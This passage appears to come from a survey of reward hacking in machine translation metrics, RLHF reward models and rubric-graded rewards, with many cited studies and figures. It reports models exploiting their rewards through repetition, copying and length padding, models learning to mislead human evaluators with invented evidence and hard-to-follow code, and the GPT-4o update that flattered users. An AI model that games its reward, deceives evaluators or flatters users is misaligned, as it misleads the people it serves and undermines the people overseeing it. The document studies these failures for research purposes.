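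The other experiment used a small version of BLEURT to train a German–English translator. The translator's BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of very long sentences became increasingly repetitive, with phrases such as "and then, you know" recurring. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 had repeats in more than 40 percent of their three-word sequences, and only 0.01 percent were longer than 180 tokens. Among long translations sampled during the translator's training, the very repetitive ones had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, and the least repetitive ones averaged 42.3. A stronger KL penalty did not remove the problem. The researchers measured repetition only for source sentences of more than 180 tokens, so the higher test score may reflect a real improvement on ordinary sentences.

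### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A learned metric can also choose among translations without further training. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022) reports that BLEU often scores a machine translation well above a second human translation of the same sentence, whereas BLEURT and COMET usually score the human one higher, as professional raters do. Selecting translations with high BLEURT or COMET scores should therefore bring machine output closer to human quality.

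These metrics need a reference, which a system in use doesn't have. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the system's own samples instead. The system draws a set $S$ of translations, often 100 or more, and scores each one against all the others as if they were references. It then selects the translation with the highest average score,

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in S}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y' \in S} u(y, y'),$$

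where $u$ is the metric. The selected translation is the one that agrees best with the rest of the samples, as the metric measures agreement.

For example, suppose a system samples three translations of a sentence about a bridge that closed in 1970:

- A. "The bridge was closed in 1970."
- B. "They shut the bridge in 1970."
- C. "The bridge was shut in 1980."

C shares wording with both of the others. Suppose a metric gives A and B a similarity of 0.80, and would give C a similarity of 0.90 to each of them if the years matched. If the metric subtracts 0.02 for the wrong year, C averages 0.88 and the other two average 0.84, so the system selects the translation with the wrong year. The metric has to subtract more than 0.10 for the system to select A or B.

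Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found this fault in COMET. They applied MBR decoding to 100 samples for each of about 2,000 sentences, half German–English and half English–German. In one sentence, a musician left a band in 1970, and COMET selected a translation that gave the year as 1980. In another, it selected a misspelling of the Algerian president's name. The researchers checked the apparent number errors by hand:

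| Metric used for MBR decoding | Numbers translated wrongly |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ (overlap of characters and words) | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on direct assessment | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM ratings | 16.6% |

COMET did better in an earlier test in 2021, when WMT's organisers swapped numbers in correct translations and COMET mostly scored the correct version higher. But real candidates differ in many ways at once, so how much an error lowers the score also matters. Amrhein and Sennrich measured this by changing one item at a time in a good translation. Changing an ordinary noun lowered COMET's score by 0.23 on average, changing a name by 0.07, and changing a number by 0.04. The drops were larger when they used human references instead of samples, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number.

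They then tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 examples with deliberate errors in names and numbers to its roughly 640,000 training examples, and lowering the ratings of the added ones. The agreement between numbers in the source and the translation rose only from 90.3 to 92.7 percent for German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 percent for English–German. Ordinary beam search reached almost 96 percent in both directions. The repair changed COMET's correlation with human rankings of systems by no more than 0.006 on average, so someone who looked only at the correlation would have missed both the fault and the improvement.

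### One translation for every sentence

MBR decoding can only select from what the system already writes. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to optimise translators for six metrics in turn, and found that training can go further than selection.

For English–German, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15 percent, while BLEU dropped to zero. The translator had learned to produce the same garbled German hotel review for many different sentences. The review praises the location and the helpful staff twice, and two nearly identical versions of it made up more than a third of the output on a test set of 3,003 sentences. BLEURT scores the review highly against almost any reference, including 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

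The translator's training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such text easy to produce. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias, but they didn't test this directly. Early in the run, before the collapse, BLEURT and COMET both improved, although BLEU fell. The highest BLEURT score came after 5,750 steps, when the translations were already useless, so a team that picked the version with the best score would have kept a broken translator.

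Training on BARTScore, a metric that uses a language model's probabilities and no human ratings, also produced nonsense. A German–English translator trained on it wrote "Mallorca!" over and over, much like the loops that score well on perplexity.

COMET was more robust. Training on it lowered BLEU by 15 percent but did not cause a collapse, and training on BLEURT and COMET together prevented the repeated hotel reviews. Yan and colleagues warn that their method finds a fault only when the other metrics don't share it. COMET's insensitivity to numbers would be easy to miss in this experiment, because a wrong year changes little of a sentence.

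### Evaluating with the metric that was optimised

These failures also make it harder to judge results. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The usual precaution is to optimise one metric and report another, but most learned metrics start from similar models and are trained on similar ratings, so they may share faults.

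Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the precaution with human raters. They generated 128 translations of each sentence with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to select among them. Selecting with MetricX raised the average score across all languages on XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, from 82.3 to 85.5. Experts then rated translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs. They generally rated translations selected with any single learned metric no better than the system's ordinary output, and in some cases significantly worse.

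In one Chinese passage, a seller hasn't shipped an order yet but can send it in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET both selected a fluent translation that says the item is out of stock. Such choices may explain why this study, unlike earlier ones, found no real gains from MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains came largely from better fluency and style, which modern language models already have, so the metrics' mistakes in judging accuracy now matter more.

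Choosing translations by their average rank across many metrics worked better. The best combination was significantly better than ordinary output, presumably because the metrics make different mistakes. In the example above, COMETKiwi and COMET gave the out-of-stock translation lower scores. Only one person rated each translation, so the results for individual language pairs are less certain than the overall result.

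Pombal and colleagues looked at how the scores become distorted. These are their results for English–Chinese:

| Method | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 87.2 | 72.9 | 87.3 | 44.5 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 40.2 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 39.1 |

Each metric gives its highest score to the translations chosen with it. An earlier rule of thumb says that if one system scores one COMET point above another, people will prefer it more than 90 percent of the time, but this applies only if neither system was optimised for COMET. At the 2024 WMT competition, a system that used MBR decoding with COMET ranked first on all 11 language pairs by the automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

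Switching metrics would not have corrected this. For comparisons involving that system, COMET agreed with the human rankings about as well as XCOMET and MetricX did, and slightly better among the strongest systems. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, which learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. It is trained on systems that didn't optimise COMET, and its predictions replace the inflated scores. Agreement with human rankings rose only from 67.8 to 68.5 percent among the strongest systems and was unchanged overall.

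Interference did less damage when a metric was used only to select training data. According to most metrics, including BLEU, models trained on the 80,000 examples, out of 10 million, with the highest scores from a metric did better than models trained on a random sample. A metric used this way affects the output only indirectly, through what the model learns from existing translations.

### Patching a reward in 2026

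Many languages have too few human translations to serve as references, so quality estimation is the only practical reward. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained translation models for about 100 languages using MetricX and untranslated text. When MetricX was the only reward, the policies learned to exploit it in several ways.

A very small model learned to write every translation twice, though larger models did not. MetricX can also take a reference translation as input, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. Other policies copied or paraphrased the source without translating it, and MetricX gave an exact copy a perfect score. For an English passage that should have been translated into Chinese, an English paraphrase scored −0.66 and a Japanese translation scored −3.59, on a scale from −25 to 0 where 0 is best.

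Liu and colleagues added a check for each exploit, and some of the checks created a need for others. The first was a word-alignment score, intended to catch translations that add or omit content. An embedding model gives each word a vector, and a source word and a translated word form a pair if each is similar enough to the other. With $k$ pairs, $m$ words in the source and $n$ in the translation, the score is

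$$r_{\text{wa}} = \frac{2k}{m+n}.$$

Padding increases $n$ without adding pairs, and omissions reduce $k$, so both lower the score.

Neither MetricX nor the alignment score checks which language a translation is in, so a policy could earn a high reward for translating into the wrong language. The researchers therefore added GlotLID, a program that identifies more than 1,600 languages. But the alignment score also rewards words copied from the source, since a word matches itself. This encouraged sentences that mixed the two languages, which GlotLID often missed. The researchers then added MaskLID, which finds passages in another language and masks them so they earn no alignment credit.

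The full reward, which the researchers call WALAR, is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,} \\ r_{\text{qe}}(x,y) + 20\, r_{\text{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{qe}}$ is the MetricX score and $y'$ is the translation with the mixed-language passages masked. The language check is a threshold, so nothing can make up for failing it. The other two parts form a sum, in which raising the alignment score by 0.1 makes up for 2 points of errors on the MetricX scale. This may favour word-for-word translations over good free ones. None of the checks looks specifically for wrong numbers or names, either. (*RIVAL (2025)* takes a different approach and keeps updating the scorer during training.)

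The table shows what each part contributed for LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, the model that improved most. The scores are averages over translation into and out of seven languages, covering 1,414 directions. This version of BLEU tokenizes all languages the same way, and XCOMET gives the lowest possible score to output in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | XCOMET |
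|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The version without word alignment has the best XCOMET score, but its BLEU score is well below the starting model's. Liu and colleagues attribute the low BLEU score to added content. Because they expected training on MetricX to inflate learned metrics, they also used BLEU to choose the weight of 20. Raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased BLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 on separate validation data while slightly lowering both learned metrics. At 25, all three got worse. BLEU works badly as a target for a strong optimiser, but it was a useful check here because the policy had not trained on it. Choosing the weight this way still optimises for BLEU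 to some extent, though far less than training on it would.

The researchers also tried rejection sampling, a weaker optimiser, with the same reward and 32 translations of each sentence. It achieved about 70 percent of reinforcement learning's gain in BLEU but only about a third of the gain in XCOMET. Some of reinforcement learning's additional XCOMET gain may therefore be metric interference, since XCOMET and MetricX share several faults.

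Other evidence suggests that most of the improvement was real. The average score from Gemini 3 Flash, a language model that graded the translations against human references, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Native speakers also compared translations from before and after training without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42 percent of cases and the original model's in 24 percent, with the rest tied. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51 and 10 percent. The human comparison covers only two of the 1,414 directions, but a model that was mainly exploiting its reward would be unlikely to win both so clearly.

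## Reward models trained on human preferences

Translation experts broadly agree on what counts as an error, so they can mark a text on a fixed scale. Summaries, stories and chatbot answers are harder to mark. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked raters to score texts from 1 to 10. Good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy changed and they got used to its output. The researchers then asked raters only to choose the best of several texts, which people do more consistently.

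A reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and its output is then used as the reward to train a policy. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ziegler's group used it because they considered formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE insufficient, and they noted that using ROUGE as a reward had made summaries worse.

### From choices to a score

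A reward model gives each text $y$ a number $r(x, y)$ for the prompt $x$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person choosing one text over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen text and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

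$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Suppose a rater prefers the accurate summary A of the Mill Bridge article to the false summary C. If the reward model scores A one point higher, it gives this choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores C one point higher, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The update raises A's score and lowers C's in both cases, but it is almost three times as strong when the model scored C higher.

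The reward model's loss contains no information about why a rater preferred one summary to another. If accurate summaries in the data also tend to be longer, the model can predict many choices correctly by giving longer summaries higher scores.

### Copied sentences and a reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues collected about 60,000 human choices, each among four summaries, for Reddit posts and about as many for news articles. They used these choices to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The resulting summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

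| Result | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied from the source | 71% | 98% |
| Raters preferred it to a human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred it to the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

Copying helps accuracy because a sentence taken from an article usually remains true. A model that had only imitated human summaries was accurate in 8 of 30 cases on one set and 19 of 30 on another. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was an easy way for the policy to meet them.

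Raters preferred the copied text to summaries written by people, and the researchers suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers agreed 61 percent of the time, but a researcher and a hired rater agreed only 38 percent of the time. Random choices would agree 25 percent of the time. The reward model seems to have learned the raters' choices well enough, but those choices did not match what the researchers wanted.

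The same project produced a stranger failure on another task, continuing passages of fiction in a happy tone. The reward combined the reward model's score with a KL penalty that kept the text close to ordinary language. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural language while optimising for the lowest scores. The researchers had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

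Removing the penalty and rewarding a sentiment classifier's score caused the opposite failure. The policy wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!", which scored highly but were nonsense, whereas the earlier text was fluent but had the worst possible content, exactly what raters had been told to reject.

### When summaries start to get worse

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) addressed the problem by working directly with the raters. They collected raters' choices in large batches, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters then agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

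The new reward model detected errors that earlier formulas could not. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model gave the correct version the higher score in 97.2 percent of cases. The key-word score from the Mill Bridge example cannot detect such an error. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on the reward model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate.

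To find out how far this improvement would go, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Raters compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation got stronger, people liked them less and less even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

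When the researchers used best-of-n selection to optimise for ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they optimised for any of their reward models. Learning from human preferences therefore allowed more optimisation before quality stopped improving, but it did not remove the limit.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring this decline precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI simulated them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of texts, with the higher-scoring text in each pair marked as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against the proxies.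 This setup let them compute the true reward of any output without further human judgements.

They measured how far a policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The true reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

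The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation raises the true reward at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own values for both. In best-of-n selection, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The next table applies the formula with invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Samples per prompt (n) | Distance d | True reward |
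|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, going from 16 samples to 147 improves the result little, and 60,000 samples give about as good a result as 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

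Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as much new data made a substantial difference, while repeating the same data four times had no effect.

In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both.

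Independent noise in the scores would only slow the rise in true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimisation reached texts unlike those the reward models were trained on.

Because the experiment treats one model's score as the truth, its simulated raters never get tired or overlook a false claim, and the curves show only how far a reward model departs from those raters. The paper acknowledges another source of error, the difference between the labels people give and what they actually want, but leaves it out of the experiment.

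### Later measurements of over-optimisation

Some newer methods train the policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, but they can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, performance can start to decline before the first pass through the training data is complete.

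Collecting new preferences on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model reduces over-optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in a simulation with a gold model. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three.

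The true score also does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every text by the same amount. It still ranks the texts correctly, so best-of-n selection never makes the output worse. The shape of the curve depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the texts that optimisation reaches. The rise and fall keeps appearing, though, including with rewards based on written criteria. In a medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined while the proxy rose to 72 percent.

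Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all texts suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

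$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Data limits the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ texts and give no information about the others. The policy can do no better than pick the best suitable text among those $2M$, and the expected maximum of $N$ normally distributed values grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. If a fraction $p = 0.01$ of texts suits a prompt, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5 standard deviations, a million allow 4.5, and a billion allow 5.8. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, $K$, should grow roughly in line with $\log(pM)$, because optimising less wastes information and optimising more risks over-optimisation.

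To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best true reward that selection could reach closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.992), while growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly (0.571). $\log M$ fitted almost as well as the square root (0.990), and slightly better when the simulated choices were noisy. For the larger proxies, trained on noiseless choices, the square root fitted better. The results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, and did not test policy training or human choices.

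### Length

Over-optimisation curves show that a policy has exploited its reward model but not how. Researchers have measured length more thoroughly than any other exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. They grouped answers into narrow bands of length and compared rewards before and after training within each band, so that longer answers could not explain any gain within a band.

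| Source of the choices | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Correlation of reward with length | Longer answer preferred in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, general questions | 100, 230 | 2% | 0.72 | 55.7% |
| Upvotes, technical questions | 203, 257 | 53% | 0.55 | 59.6% |
| Machine-generated, conversations | 59, 94 | 27% | 0.67 | 63.1% |

The figure of 2 percent is somewhat uncertain, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, the figure was 15 percent, and length still accounted for most of the gain.

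Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens and a target of $L$, the reward was

$$1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|.$$

On the general questions, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for answers from training on the real reward model. On conversations, the figures were 64 and 63 percent. The judges' possible preference for long answers can't fully explain these results. Choosing the longest of eight samples gave longer answers to the general questions than training on the formula did, but the judges preferred those in only 48 percent of cases. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

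Most of the bias toward length comes from the reward model. The human raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the scores of the model trained on their choices correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most pairs and made confident predictions mainly on those where the longer answer had won. When a confident prediction was wrong, it was usually because the shorter answer was better. The summarisation study found the same bias by having people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time.

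Correcting for length doesn't necessarily stop the decline. In the study of direct methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

### Stock phrases and goblins

A reward model can learn to favor style and layout in the same way. If good answers in the data often have headings and bullet points, the model may score these highly even in a reply that needs one sentence. It can also learn to favor stock phrases. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and attributes this to a fault in the model's training. A rater may well like an apology after a mistake without wanting one in every answer.

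OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a similar habit through several generations of the company's products. It reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so on average they mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other answers.

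OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. OpenAI doesn't say how it built this reward, so it may not have been a model trained on human preferences, but the case shows that a small preference in a reward can have wide effects.

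Training applied the reward only with the Nerdy setting on, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with it off. Some of the model's outputs then went into the examples that later models learned to imitate, which probably strengthened the habit. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to curb mentions of goblins. A goblin in a metaphor does little harm, and the unusual word made this habit easy to trace. A slight tendency to sound too certain could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

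### Wrong answers that convince people

People can often see when an answer is padded to make it longer, but some exploits raise the reward and also mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge answers whose correctness the researchers already knew.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and generated an argument for its choice. The evaluators, most of whom worked or studied in reading-heavy fields, had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other task, programming students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers trained one question-answering model on judgements from the same kind of task and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare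 chatbots.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | Rise in overall approval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0%, 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 14.3 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' error rate on questions rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' output, so they had not become careless.

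The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently, whereas the earlier models had sometimes defended one answer and then the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators could not easily follow this code, so they relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

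For programming tasks, Wen and colleagues used a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Training on it taught the policy to satisfy the raters without solving the problem.

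Here the fault lies mainly with the raters or their working conditions. A reward model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would still have rewarded persuasive errors. As a check, the researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The models were small by current standards and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer systems or to experts with more time. Tight limits may still be realistic, since raters who compare chatbot answers for a website often spend only about a minute on them.

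### Agreement with the user: the GPT-4o update

Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with them when they judge responses to their own questions, because people like to hear that they are right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, in the public version of ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

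The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

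On this account, much of the fault lies with the users, who rated the answers. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time, and a user who has just been told that a rash plan is brilliant doesn't yet know how it will turn out. OpenAI then gave these reactions too much weight in the reward. This explanation is the company's early assessment, and it includes no figures for how often the model flattered people or how much each change contributed.

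The checks before release shared the reward's weakness because they also relied partly on user approval. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well. Its other tests of behaviour also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to treating such judgements as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user figures are good.

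## Written rubrics graded by a language model

A thumbs-up and a reward model's score don't show why an answer was rated well or badly. In 2025 many developers went back to writing down what they wanted from an answer, as earlier designers had done with weighted sums of formulas. But they wrote the criteria in ordinary sentences and had a language model, called the judge, check the answer against each one.

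### From exact answers to written criteria

By then reinforcement learning had worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this success depends on having a right answer to check against. Medical advice and scientific explanations usually have none. Older formulas couldn't check a requirement such as "gives the reason for the closure", but a current language model can, at least roughly.

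A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats exact checking as a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the known one. Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, mentions rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that a right-or-wrong check would accept.

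For each criterion $k$, the judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Its weight $w_k$ is negative if it describes a fault. A common form of the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. An answer earns points for what it includes and for the faults it avoids.

Here is a small rubric for the Mill Bridge article, applied to the three summaries from the beginning. Summary A is accurate, B is vague, and C falsely says that the repairs caused the cracks.

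| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | C, careless judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the bridge closes for six weeks from 4 May | 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Gives repairs to cracked supports as the reason | 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mentions the bus detour | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Makes a claim the article doesn't support | −2 | no | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

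A careful judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the human readers did, whereas the keyword score put C first. The last column shows the scores from a judge that checks only for the right topics. This judge gives C full marks because C mentions May, weeks, repairs and cracked supports.

### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a rubric score can rise even though the answers haven't improved. The judge may credit an answer for something it doesn't contain, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

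To measure the judges' errors, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

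Every judge makes some mistakes from the start, so the researchers looked only at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 steps, they collected the criteria that the judge now credited and had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three panel models reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40 percent.

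| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the new credit was for things the panel could not find in the answers. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates rose about as much as the smaller policy's.

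The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the individual panel models did. Some of the credits that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been right, although this is less likely because all three panel models had to agree.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types:

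- In 36.0 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, for example by giving the closing date of a bridge but not how long it would be shut.
- In 34.6 percent, the judge filled in something that the answer had only implied or had left out.
- In 29.4 percent, the answer mentioned a related idea or the general topic but not the specific claim, as with summary C.

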